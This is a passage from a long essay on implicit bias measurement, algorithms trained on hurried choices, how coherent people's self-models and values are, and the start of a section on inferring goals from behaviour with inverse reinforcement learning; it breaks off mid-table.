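Suppose the company used the test to guess which of its managers discriminate more than the median. It would be right about 53% of the time with a correlation of 0.10 and about 58% with 0.24, compared with 50% by chance. However, measurement error makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. If the test and the measure of behaviour both have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a true one of 0.20. Defenders of the test add that small effects matter when they recur over thousands of decisions. This is a good reason to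 study those effects across a whole workforce, but it doesn't make the test any better at identifying individual managers who discriminate.

In Kurdi's analysis, IAT scores and self-reports each made a small separate contribution to predicting behaviour (standardised coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11), so the test added something to simply asking people. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* reports a similar figure, 0.12, for tests about race and hair after allowing for two self-report scales. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* reports an average correlation of only 0.08 between the IAT and 250 outcomes, ranging from 0.04 for tests about age to 0.13 for tests about Arabs. A variant of the IAT that uses a single target category did slightly better, and two other indirect measures did worse.

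In the study closest to the manager's case, the economist Dan-Olof Rooth gave IATs to recruiters in Sweden who had earlier taken part in an audit study without knowing it. Recruiters who scored one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points less likely to have invited an applicant with an Arab or Muslim name to an interview. But few of the recruiters agreed to take the test, and a correlation can't show that implicit associations caused the rejections.

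If implicit associations cause discrimination, weakening them should reduce it. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) pooled 492 studies of procedures meant to change implicit measures, with more than 87,000 participants. Many procedures shifted the scores a little, but they found no evidence that changes in scores led to changes in behaviour. This counts against the causal claim, but only to a limited extent, because the expected change in behaviour may be too small to detect easily. Suppose a procedure lowers scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and lowering them by a full standard deviation changes behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations. Behaviour should then change by 0.06 standard deviations, and a single experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that.

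### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The debate has since moved to whether the IAT measures anything distinct from ordinary attitudes. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) reports that statistical models combining several kinds of measurement gave no evidence of a separate implicit attitude. On this view, the IAT is a noisy measure of attitudes that people could have reported themselves.

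In 2025 Jordan Axt and colleagues published an adversarial collaboration, a project in which researchers who disagree design a study together. They concluded that IAT scores are valid measures of racial bias, distinct from self-reports, and predict behaviour such as trusting a partner with money. Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, responded within weeks. *Willful Incompetence* (2025) objects that indirect tests may agree because the tasks are similar, not because they measure a shared attitude. *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) adds that other indirect measures, such as those that flash a face before a word, agree only weakly with the IAT. *Who is who in social psychology?* (June 2026) credits Project Implicit with partly retreating from its earlier claims but argues that there is still no scientific justification for telling individuals about their hidden racial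 bias.

A determined opponent wrote these posts, and they don't settle whether Axt's team was right. But the objection about similar tasks is fair, because someone who switches quickly between sorting rules could do well on several such tests. The test's inventor and its critics agree that one score isn't enough to diagnose an individual.

### Bias in persons and bias in places

Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed in 2017 that implicit bias scores reflect situations more than people. They wanted to explain why an individual's score changes from one test to the next and predicts little, while the average score of a county or university is stable and correlates with racial inequalities there. They suggest that surroundings bring certain associations to mind in whoever is present, as a wave travels round a stadium while each spectator only stands up and sits down.

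Averages can also be stable because averaging removes most of the random variation in individual scores. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the true averages of counties differ by only 0.1. With 1,000 people per county, the error in each county's average is about 0.03, so the averages have a reliability of about 0.9. This would be true whether the counties differed in their surroundings or in the people who live there. Paul Connor and Ellen Evers made this kind of argument in 2020, concluding that implicit bias is probably a property of individuals which psychologists measure badly. The eight averaged tests also can't settle whether the bias comes from people or their situations, because someone who keeps the same job and neighbourhood for two years is in a stable situation. Moving people between settings and testing them repeatedly would be more informative.

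*A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* also rejects the idea of a hidden mental object and describes implicit bias as a pattern of responding shaped by a person's history. Machery (2021) is pessimistic about using indirect measures to predict what individuals do, and doubts that the notion of implicit bias is sound. *A reply to "Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare"* argues instead that flaws in the measures call for better measures and don't refute the existence of implicit bias. That is correct, but flawed measures don't provide evidence that it exists either. Ratliff and Smith avoid much of the problem by defining implicit bias as the unintentional effect of social group information on behaviour. Under this definition, the manager's half point counts as implicit bias as long as he didn't intend it, whatever caused it.

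### What the manager's attitude is

Even a perfect test would not settle how to describe the manager. The most charitable description is that he holds the attitude he avows and his ratings are lapses. He appeals to equality when he writes the hiring policy, and he would correct the ratings if he saw them. People do act against their beliefs, as when a driver who knows that a bridge is closed heads for it out of habit. But the driver turns round at the barrier, whereas the manager's ratings lean the same way across 100 applications. If he read the company's findings and the gap remained a year later, it would be harder to describe his ratings as lapses.

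His ratings are not the only behaviour that bears on his real attitude. If he also campaigns to have names removed from applications, that is behaviour too, and it takes effort. A cynic might say that the ratings show his real attitude and that the avowal is just talk, which takes no effort, but would then have to explain why half a point in the ratings reveals more about him than the campaign does. If he quietly blocked the proposal instead, the cynic's case would be much stronger.

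The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having a whole range of dispositions, such as saying it, reasoning from it, acting on it and being surprised when it seems false. His example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when other students do. The manager likewise has some of the dispositions of a person who believes in equal treatment and lacks others. In Schwitzgebel's view, the manager is in between believing and not believing, and there is no further fact about what he really believes. This is hard to fault as a description, and it directs attention to what he will do in each setting, but it doesn't explain why his dispositions divide where they do.

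In Tamar Gendler's explanation, the manager believes in equal treatment but also has an "alief", her term for an automatic response to how things appear that combines a thought, a feeling and an urge to act. In her best-known example, a visitor steps onto the glass walkway above the Grand Canyon and trembles despite believing that it is safe. Similarly, a Black-sounding name would set off an unfavourable response in the manager that his convictions can't suppress. If so, hiding the names should work better than arguing with him, and practising other responses might help too.

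But rating an application is more deliberate than trembling, since it takes several minutes and the manager could give reasons for his 6.5. The alief could still influence the rating by affecting how he reads the application, so that a gap in employment looks like idleness under one name and bad luck under another. Gendler's account also predicts that argument won't change such responses, but the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has cited experiments in which indirectly measured attitudes did respond to reasoning.

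All these accounts are compatible with the same ratings, statements and regrets, and much of the disagreement is about which of these count as the manager's attitude. His behaviour after learning about the gap seems the best guide to what he wants, but giving his later judgement priority is a normative assumption that his ratings alone can't establish. The company can stop relying on his ratings without settling any of this, because it owes the applicants equal treatment whatever he wants.

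### Training an algorithm on hurried choices

A platform that recommends films or posts has only its users' clicks, not a statement of what they want. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that this matters when people choose quickly, because stereotypes and gut reactions influence quick choices more than slow ones. A program trained on quick choices would then treat the extra bias as something users want.

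They express this as a formula. If a post is worth u to a user, the probability that she clicks on it is

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u × (1 − b)))

where b is zero for posts by people in her own group. For other people's posts b measures bias, and it is larger when she is in a hurry. Suppose u is 1. She clicks on a post from her own group with probability 0.73. For an equally good post by someone else, the probability is 0.71 if b is 0.1 and 0.67 if b is 0.3. A program that ranks posts by clicks will put the outsider's post lower, although she values the two equally. (The formula misbehaves when u is negative, since b then makes clicks on outsiders' posts more likely. Subtracting a fixed penalty would express the idea better.)

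To test the idea, the researchers showed people film recommendations, each with a randomly assigned first name and initial that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Participants chose four films from a list of 42. Some had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for the same set of people, whose choices had not been used to train either one. The first experiment had 981 participants, and the second had 753, all of them white men.

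| Experiment and condition | How much more often people chose films recommended by their own group | How much higher the algorithm ranked those films |
|---|---|---|
| First, unhurried | 0.9 or 1.4 percentage points | 1.0 places |
| First, hurried | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| Second, unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
| Second, hurried | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

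The paper gives two figures for the unhurried group in the first experiment, one in the text and one in a results table. By either figure, hurrying seems to have at least doubled the bias in people's choices. The researchers think participants in a hurry took in the names without deciding to, and the algorithm learned the resulting bias.

The second experiment fits this explanation less well, because hurrying made the ranking more biased but not the choices it came from. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many similar cases, so it can bring out a small bias that is hard to see among noisy individual choices. It also turns small differences in predicted clicks into whole places in a ranking. But an algorithm can also pick up a chance difference in its training data and apply it to every film it ranks, so a clear gap in the ranking doesn't prove there was a real one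 in the choices. In *Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments*, Agan (2025) registered a larger test with 3,200 white men. Some would have five minutes and others only one, because nobody knows how fast people must go before they start choosing automatically.

A ranking learned from people's choices can also influence later choices, because people tend to choose from the top of a list. In a third experiment, hurried participants chose films from their own group more often than other films, by 0.8 points when the list was in random order and by about 4.3 points when an algorithm trained on earlier hurried choices had ordered it.

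### Two Facebook algorithms

The researchers also audited Facebook by asking 662 American users to share their screens. They compared News Feed, which orders friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a separate survey, users said they thought harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

Users rated how much they wanted to see each of the first 60 News Feed items that came from a person. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of their own race 1.19 places higher. Users rated friend suggestions by how familiar the person was, and the researchers detected no difference by race in these. When they repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. They again found no clear bias in friend suggestions, although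 the smaller sample could have missed one.

Users' ratings hardly favoured their own group. In the American sample, people of the user's own race had written 45% of the posts users said they most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 60% of the posts users had recently liked or commented on. None of the 50 users whom the researchers asked guessed that the study was about race, which suggests that users weren't hiding a preference.

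The audit is weaker evidence about haste than the experiments, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. News Feed may favour close friends, who are more often of the same race, though the gap remained when the researchers left out family. The ratings also differ in kind, since one is about wanting to see a post and the other is about knowing a person. Still, the audit shows that a ranking can favour a group that users, by their own account, don't favour.

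### Correcting for haste

Agan and colleagues suggest two remedies. A platform could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, learn which kinds of content get more or fewer clicks than those answers would predict, and adjust everyone's ranking. Alternatively, it could compare a quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as writing a comment, and extrapolate to what users would choose if they deliberated fully. Neither method requires the platform to know anyone's race. Deleting race from the data wouldn't be enough, because an algorithm can often infer it from other details.

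Suppose the manager also gives each application a quick first score, and the gap between names is 0.8 points in the quick scores and 0.5 in his careful ratings. If haste doubles his bias, the bias accounts for 0.3 points of the gap in the careful ratings, and the remaining 0.2 looks like a real preference for white applicants. If haste multiplies his bias by 1.6, the bias accounts for all 0.5 points and no preference is left. Both multipliers fit his scores equally well, so the company would have to get the right one from somewhere else.

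Both remedies also assume that slower answers are closer to what people want. Agan and colleagues call deliberate choices "preferences" for convenience and admit that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain. Deliberation gives people time to notice a bias, but also to think of a respectable reason for it. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using algorithms as thought partners that help people reach judgements they can stand by on reflection. For the manager, this could mean showing him the same application under both names, with the rating he gave each, and asking which rating he wants to keep.

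## In what sense a self-model can be coherent

A self-model can be consistent and stable without being accurate. The hiring manager who thinks he is fair to every applicant has a self-model with no contradictions on that point, and he may have held it for thirty years, but it doesn't match his ratings.

A self-model can also have other combinations of the three properties. A woman says at thirty that her work comes first. At thirty-two she has a daughter and says that her daughter comes first. Each statement fits her behaviour at the time, so her self-model is accurate but not stable. A teacher believes that he is shy and also that he loves an audience. He remembers his shyness before parties and his love of an audience before lessons, so he predicts himself well, even though the two beliefs conflict as stated. A student takes up a new philosophy every term and describes himself in ways that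 never contradict each other but that he never lives by, so his self-model is only consistent. Another man believes for decades that he never loses his temper and also that his temper gets him what he wants at work, but he shouts at home and is meek in the office, so his self-model is stable but neither accurate nor consistent.

### If-then patterns

The teacher could remove his contradiction by saying when each belief applies: he is shy with strangers and at ease in front of a class. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that personality itself takes this form. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists had looked for people who were more conscientious or friendly than others in every setting, but the correlations between people's behaviour in different settings were disappointingly low. Psychologists usually responded by averaging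 each person's behaviour over many settings. Mischel and Shoda thought this discarded the most distinctive part of personality, which is how a person's behaviour changes from one setting to another. In the same way, knowing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles leaves out how the weather changes in each city.

Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp. Observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each and recorded their behaviour in five situations: when another child teased them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers compared each child with the average child in the same situation, so that a child didn't count as unusual merely for getting angrier when teased. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after an adult's warning, but less aggressive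 than the others when a child approached in a friendly way. Another was most aggressive when children were friendly, but not especially aggressive when adults gave warnings.

On average, a child's profile drawn from half of the occasions resembled the one drawn from the other half, so these differences were not only noise around the child's general level of aggression. The mean correlation between the two profiles was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. The figure for verbal aggression was 0.48 when the researchers used only the three unpleasant situations, so the children were not just reacting to whether a situation was pleasant or unpleasant. These correlations are moderate and come from one summer in one place. Each child's correlation also rests on only five points, so the averages are more reliable than any single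 profile.

Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed a study in which observers watched 63 college students for signs of conscientiousness in class, in the library and in their dormitories. Students who called themselves consistent were no more consistent across settings than those who called themselves variable, but their if-then profiles were much more stable. The average correlation was near 0.5 for the first group and negligible for the second. A student who says she is consistent may be noticing that she always hands in her essays on time and always leaves her room in a mess. Nobody asked the students what they had in mind, and the sample was small, but the result suggests that people's sense of their own consistency reflects the stability of their if-then profiles, which older research had missed.

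The careful spender can therefore say that she is careful at the supermarket and free with money on holiday, and her self-model will be consistent and accurate while her choices shift. But if she keeps adding conditions, her self-model could become just a list of what she did. One way to judge how many conditions she needs is to see how briefly they let someone record her choices. She made 200 choices, picking the cheaper option 90 times out of 100 at the supermarket and 20 times out of 100 on holiday. With only her overall rate of 55%, the shortest code for the whole record takes about 199 bits, or yes-or-no answers. With a separate rate for each place, it takes about 119 bits, plus only about 4 to state the extra rate. Splitting both rates by day of the week would mean stating 12 more rates, which would take about 46 bits, but if the day makes no real difference, the closer fit would save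 only about 9. A separate rule for every purchase would leave nothing else to encode, but the list of rules would be as long as the record.

By this standard "except on holiday" is a good condition, but it may not be the best one, because "holiday" only labels a place and a time. Before choosing their five situations, Mischel and Shoda's team asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and picked out the conditions these people added unprompted, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Teasing can happen at lunch or in the woodwork room, so a rule about teasing also applies in places nobody has observed. If the careful spender loses interest in prices whenever she is with friends she rarely sees, a rule about friends will predict her spending both at the seaside and at a wedding in November, while "except on holiday" would get the wedding wrong.

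Some influences on her choices will never be part of her self-model, however many conditions she allows. A rule such as "if I have just thought of a high number, I will pay more for wine" might well be accurate, but she is unlikely to discover it and would see no reason to act on it if she did.

### Coherence that people make for themselves

Several philosophers think that people fit their behaviour to their self-model, as well as the reverse. David Velleman gives the example of a man walking up Fifth Avenue who realises that he has no idea what he is doing there, and stops. Velleman thinks people have a standing desire to make sense of what they do, so they lean towards actions that they expect of themselves and could explain. This tends to make their self-models accurate, because they avoid doing things that their self-models can't explain.

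Richard Moran makes a related point in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) about avowal, which is stating an attitude as one's own. Someone who wants to know whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky, not into her mind. Similarly, when the careful spender says she wants to save, she is mostly answering the question of whether saving is worthwhile, and she makes up her mind by answering it. Victoria McGeer adds that people then regulate themselves to live up to what they have said. On her account, a woman who announces she wants to save has an authority on the matter that her bank lacks, because she can make the statement true.

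Marvin Minsky argues in *Self-Models and Self-Consistency* that the benefit is practical. People can't carry out a plan of many steps without some idea of what they will do at each one, and a brain is far too complicated to predict in detail. So they describe themselves with a few simple traits, such as being tidy, and use these to discard plans they wouldn't stick to. They find it gratifying to predict themselves correctly, so they train themselves to behave as described. The self-fulfilling loop of the woman who gives to street collectors is an example.

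Minsky asks why one person should be generally neat, rather than tidy in some ways and messy in others. The behaviour of the students Mischel and Shoda describe suggests that people are often mixed in this way. If people trained themselves to match broad traits, students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious should have behaved more consistently between the library and the dormitory. They didn't. People may still train themselves to match narrower descriptions, which would help to explain why the students had stable profiles of behaviour across situations. But the students might equally have had those profiles first and described them afterwards.

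A person can also keep a commitment for reasons they misdescribe. Suppose a man visits his aunt every Sunday and says he does it because he is fond of her, but he began the week after she mentioned her will and is hoping to inherit. He has never missed a week, so his explanation predicts his behaviour perfectly. Someone who relied on it to learn what he values would still be misled.

McGeer could reply that the nephew's avowal is about what he will hold himself to, not about how the habit began. If the aunt leaves her money to a home for cats and he still comes on Sundays, fondness explains the visits now, and saying for years that he was fond of her may have helped make it true. If he stops coming, the avowal was false by its own standard. This is a good reply about his future visits, but it gives up the claim that fondness explains the past ones, and until the aunt changes her will, nobody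 can tell whether he would keep coming.

The reply also doesn't ensure that the commitment is the person's own. People who accepted reversed answers in a political survey went on to give reasons for them, and a week later their opinions had moved toward those answers. They were doing what Moran describes, considering the question and making up their minds, but an experimenter had chosen the answers they started from. Minsky sees the same danger in cults, which first separate recruits from their families and friends and then supply them with new ideals.

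Moran allows that a person can know she has a belief without being able to avow it. He describes a patient whose analyst convinces her, on good evidence, that she believes someone has betrayed her. When she thinks about that person, she can find no betrayal. Her self-model may be accurate, but it describes a belief she can't endorse.

### Whether there is anyone to describe

Daniel Dennett argued in a 1992 essay that a self is like a van's centre of gravity, which isn't one of the van's parts. In his account, people's brains produce stories about what they did and why, and the self is the imaginary point at the centre of these stories, a "centre of narrative gravity". Like a character in a novel, it has only the properties that the stories and the behaviour behind them settle. There is no answer to whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his back, and on this view some questions about what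 a person really wanted have no answer either.

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, defends a more radical version in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He imagines a real Anna Karenina who survives her attempt to kill herself and is asked why she did it. Readers accept that Tolstoy's Anna has no motives beyond the text. Chater thinks the real Anna would have no hidden store of motives either and would make up her answer on the spot, as people in choice blindness experiments do. In his view, people aren't random because each new thought builds on earlier ones, much as judges decide new cases from old rulings.

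Chater's view easily accounts for the people who priced an annoying sound according to the first number they heard, then priced longer sounds in proportion. It can also account for the children at the camp, since someone who always follows precedent will develop a stable profile. It accounts less easily for wants that need no precedent, such as hunger, or for a newborn's temperament. A mind with many lasting precedents is also hard to tell apart from one with settled preferences. The two differ mainly over questions the person has not yet been asked. If the careful spender has a settled rate for trading money against sea views, there is a right answer about what she would pay for a table she has never seen, but if she has only precedents, there may be no answer until somebody asks.

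A self-model can be accurate on either view. A van's centre of gravity is an abstraction, but a driver who underestimates its height may tip the van over on a sharp bend. Similarly, the teacher would be wrong to think he is at ease with strangers, even if his self is only a pattern in what he says and does.

### Learning about one's own values

People often talk as if their values were there to be discovered. They say, for example, that they thought they wanted something but were disappointed when they tried it. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) take such remarks literally in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They propose that people have beliefs about their own values and update them using evidence from reward, meaning the brain's signals of enjoyment, disgust and the like.

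In their example, a man eats escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that he values them. Then someone tells him that escamoles are ant larvae, and his disgust lowers his estimate of how much he values them. Then he hears that they are healthy. This gives him no new feeling, but he already believes that he values health, so his estimate rises again. Finally, he reflects that the thought of any insect in his mouth would disgust him, and he partly discounts the disgust.

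The last step is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose he starts with a 0.2 probability that escamoles are contrary to his values, and he would feel disgust with probability 0.9 if they are and 0.1 if they are not. Feeling disgust then raises the 0.2 to 0.69. But if he knows that insects would disgust him with probability 0.95 if escamoles are contrary to his values and 0.9 if they are not, it rises only to 0.21. His disgust is very weak evidence about his values in this case, because he would probably feel it either way.

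All this describes how people think about their values, and they could think this way even if the word "values" referred to nothing. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell give a test for whether it refers to something. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can learn and make predictions about him because thousands of pages describe the same boy. A person's values are real in this sense to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly summarizes all the reward signals her brain receives. Whether one does is an empirical question, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that the answer could turn out to be no. The test is much the same as the one for the careful spender's if-then rules, applied to rewards instead of purchases.

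The test distinguishes a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. If a woman's rewards follow one pattern before she has children and a different one afterwards, two valuations summarise them better than one, and her values have changed. If a man thinks he values power, and then feels sick at the prospect of mistreating other people to get it, he may realise that he would always have felt this way, in which case he was wrong about his values and they have not changed.

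In the discussion below the essay, one reader describes rats that avoid very salty water until their bodies run short of salt, and then seek it out. We could say that the rats' values changed or that they always valued a balanced body. Wentworth and Lorell prefer whichever description summarises the rewards better, which seems reasonable for rats. This test is harder to apply to people. Wentworth and Lorell would treat the rush from a drug as interference with the reward signal, as when half of a television screen turns blue. Another commenter replies that some users say the drug is awesome and they want more of it. Describing the rush as interference can be just as compact as describing it as something the user values, and then the test gives no reason to prefer either description.

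A comment headed *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* raises the case of a sadist who finds hurting people pleasurable, wishes he didn't, and never does it. A compact summary of his rewards must include both the pleasure and his revulsion at it, but it won't show whether the pleasure is one of his values or a malfunction that conflicts with them. Compression can reveal a pattern, but deciding which parts of it are his values requires a normative assumption.

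Looking only at rewards may also be too narrow. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that a person's values lie partly in how she divides up the possibilities before she evaluates any of them, as well as in the brain's explicit representations of how rewarding outcomes are or how useful actions are. An honest shopper may never weigh the reward of stealing pasta, because stealing it isn't among the options she considers.

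### Parts with different aims

The sadist seems to be at odds with himself, possibly because parts of his mind want different things. Wei Dai's LessWrong post *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* describes a deliberately simple agent of this kind. Its unconscious part, the "master", wants health, sex, status and power. Its conscious part, the "slave", controls everything the agent says and does. The master can't act, but it can make the slave feel pleasure or pain, and it can change what the slave wants.

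Suppose the master gives the slave a passion for number theory, as a route to status. The agent says that it loves mathematics for its own sake, and it is sincere, because the part that speaks doesn't know about the master. Years later, it suddenly becomes convinced that mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics. The agent's self-model was consistent, and it was accurate about everything the conscious part could observe, but it left out the master, and its stability depended on the master.

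Wei Dai then asks whose preferences an observer should extract from this agent. If the observer treats it as a single agent, the master's aims look like the real ones and mathematics is only a means. If only conscious beings matter, the slave's preferences should count, but they would depend on the day the observer asked. A compromise is also possible, though Wei Dai says he doesn't understand the rationale for it.

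Readers have questioned the psychology. One argues that the master is really evolution, which can't intervene on particular occasions, and that torture wouldn't hurt if something in the mind could switch off pain whenever that served its status. The same reader doubts that a status-seeking master would choose mathematics, and thinks intense interests are more likely to be side effects of a general tendency to get absorbed in whatever one's society encourages. These are good objections to the master as a literal part of the brain. They matter less to the example's main purpose, which is to show that a person could report her motives sincerely and still leave out what determines them.

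Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* starts from predictive processing, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and corrects its errors. An extension of the theory, active inference, holds that people also act to make their predictions come true. Kulveit adds that evolution has built in many small subsystems, each of which tracks one variable, such as hunger or social status, and "predicts" that it will be at a desirable level. When it isn't, the subsystem signals an error, which creates pressure to act. The subsystems compete or bargain over what the person does, and the results of bargaining needn't maximise any single utility function. The conscious part mostly deals with other people and explains the outcome to them.

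This account predicts that people will be fairly consistent when one subsystem controls the choice, as when they exchange money for shares, and much less consistent when they trade money against free time or friendship. That fits the experiments in which people ranked similar goods reliably but had no steady exchange rate between unlike things. But these results aren't strong evidence for subsystems, because Slovic's view that people construct such rates on the spot predicts them too.

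In the comments, Kulveit gives predictive processing a probability of 0.95 as an account of perception, active inference 0.6, and the picture of competing parts 0.8. His most persistent critic agrees that inferring values from behaviour is hard, but doubts that active inference gives any reason to think so. Researchers have extended predictive processing from perception to action in several ways, and at least one produces a perfect maximiser of expected utility. The critic also points out that people often seek surprises. If people do try to prove their own predictions right, he thinks the habit could have evolved because it is useful among social creatures, and could operate even when they have no reason to think anyone is watching. He suggests an experiment on animals that don't live in groups, in which an animal is told that it is doing worse at a task than it really is. The experimenters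 would then correct the feedback and see whether the animal's performance drifts back to the level it had believed it was at. Without a result like that, the case for competing parts depends on other evidence, and Kulveit mostly cites psychotherapy and meditation.

Steven Byrnes's *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* explains inner conflict with fewer agents. Byrnes thinks the brain contains thoughts, each of which is more or less motivating. A person lying in bed has a motivating thought about herself getting up and another about how soft the pillow feels. Only the thought about getting up has her in it, so she takes it to be what she wants and experiences the pillow as an outside force stopping her. She says, "I want to get up, but I can't." On Byrnes's account, both motives have the same kind of cause, and nothing in the brain corresponds to the inner chooser she pictures struggling against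 the pillow.

If he is right, people can achieve consistency by disowning whatever doesn't fit. The woman in bed has no contradiction in her self-model because she treats one of her two motives as an obstacle. The hiring manager does something similar if he calls the half point in his ratings a lapse. But such a self-model predicts behaviour badly unless it also includes the obstacles. To predict when the woman will get up, for example, one has to take the pillow into account.

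Byrnes also argues that self-models affect motivation less than people expect. Some long-term meditators report that they no longer have any sense of making decisions, yet many of them still write books and pursue tenure. Byrnes allows that self-models can influence motivation in one way, by association. If the idea of driving to the beach brings to mind sitting in traffic, someone may stay at home, and a self-model can link ideas in the same way. This limited influence is closer to the modest effects in the better experiments on self-perception than to Minsky's picture of people training themselves into their traits.

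### The rational agent inside

Many economists suppose that people have coherent preferences beneath this disorder, but that inattention, weak self-control and other psychological quirks obscure them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover these preferences "preference purification". Its best-known advocates are Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want policymakers to steer people towards what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control.

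Han Bleichrodt and colleagues showed in 2001 how this could work for a doctor treating an unconscious patient. The patient has answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor fits a model of choice to the answers, with two extra components, one for how people distort probabilities and one for the extra weight they give to losses. The doctor then removes both components and chooses the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

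Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The economists they criticise describe the shell in detail but don't explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be coherent. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, the median student who had been given a coffee mug wanted $7.12 to part with it, while the median student who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being given a mug rather than offered one is a poor reason to double its value, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

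The same gap appears in a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $500,000 be a, and that of $2,500,000 be b. The first preference means a > 0.10b + 0.89a, so 0.11a > 0.10b. The second means 0.10b > 0.11a. No values of a and b satisfy both, so expected utility theory requires giving up one of the two preferences, but it doesn't determine which.

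Infante and colleagues use an imagined character, SuperReasoner, to test whether better reasoning would settle such cases. He has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They ask whether SuperReasoner's choice would also depend on where the cake is, and it might. If seeing the cake makes Joe want it, and he has no decisive reason to prefer either cake or fruit, then he would have nothing further to work out even if he were more intelligent. Self-control would help only if he had already decided against the cake.

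Purification works in some cases. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing and the prices give an objective ranking. The people who overlooked the better pair of gambles in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment made the same kind of mistake. Apples and Mars bars have no such objective ranking, and neither do money and mugs.

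Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. Infante and colleagues, replying to Hausman in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs only structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. An economist could then look for preferences that fit together without claiming that any hidden reasoning produced them. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't obviously help with the mug, because valuations of $3.12, $5 and $7.12 can each belong to a set of preferences that fit together.

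A more limited kind of rational structure is more plausible. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people's values rationally generate one another, so an observer can infer some of them from others as well as from behaviour. The man who ate escamoles came to value them more when he heard that they were healthy. Someone who knew that he cared about his health could have predicted this without seeing him eat. Such links give the improvising mind more depth than Chater allows, and they don't require a complete ranking of everything.

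### What the experiments leave standing

Hardly any of the experiments in the earlier sections threaten the consistency of a self-model. They found contradictions among people's choices, prices and ratings, and most people don't mention social security numbers or the order of stockings on a table when they describe themselves. But consistency is also the easiest property to get. The careful spender can remove a contradiction by adding an exception or calling August a lapse.

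A person's self-model can still be accurate about what they do in situations they know well, provided that it is limited to specified situations. It is much less reliable about why they do it, and about what they would do in situations they have never been in. A commitment can make a self-model more accurate from now on, but it can't correct a mistaken account of the past.

People can easily overestimate how stable they are. The children's profiles persisted over a summer, but the correlations were below 0.5. People may feel steadier than this because they revise their memories to match their current views, as the students in the school busing experiment did. A self-description that hasn't changed in twenty years is therefore weak evidence that the person has stayed the same.

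The careful spender could still have a self-model with all three properties, if she kept it modest. It could include that she prefers to pay less for the same thing wherever she is, and that she stops looking at prices when she is with friends she rarely sees. It would be more accurate if she left blank how much a table by the sea is worth to her, because she may not have a figure until she opens the menu.

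## What behaviour can and cannot show about goals

A woman puts a salad in the fridge every morning for dinner, but leaves it there every night and eats cake. A program that does her shopping has recorded this for a year and now predicts it perfectly. To decide what to buy, it also has to infer what she wants, and several answers fit the record equally well.

### Three explanations of the same dinners

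In the theory of inverse reinforcement learning, a planner is the function that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, and it includes her errors and biases. Each row of the table pairs a reward function with a planner, and every pair produces the same behaviour, salad in the morning and cake at night.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | How to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Cake gives 5 at dinner. Salad gives 1 at dinner and 7 the next morning, when she feels well. | She divides each reward by 1 plus the number of half-days she must wait for it. | Keep cake out of the house |
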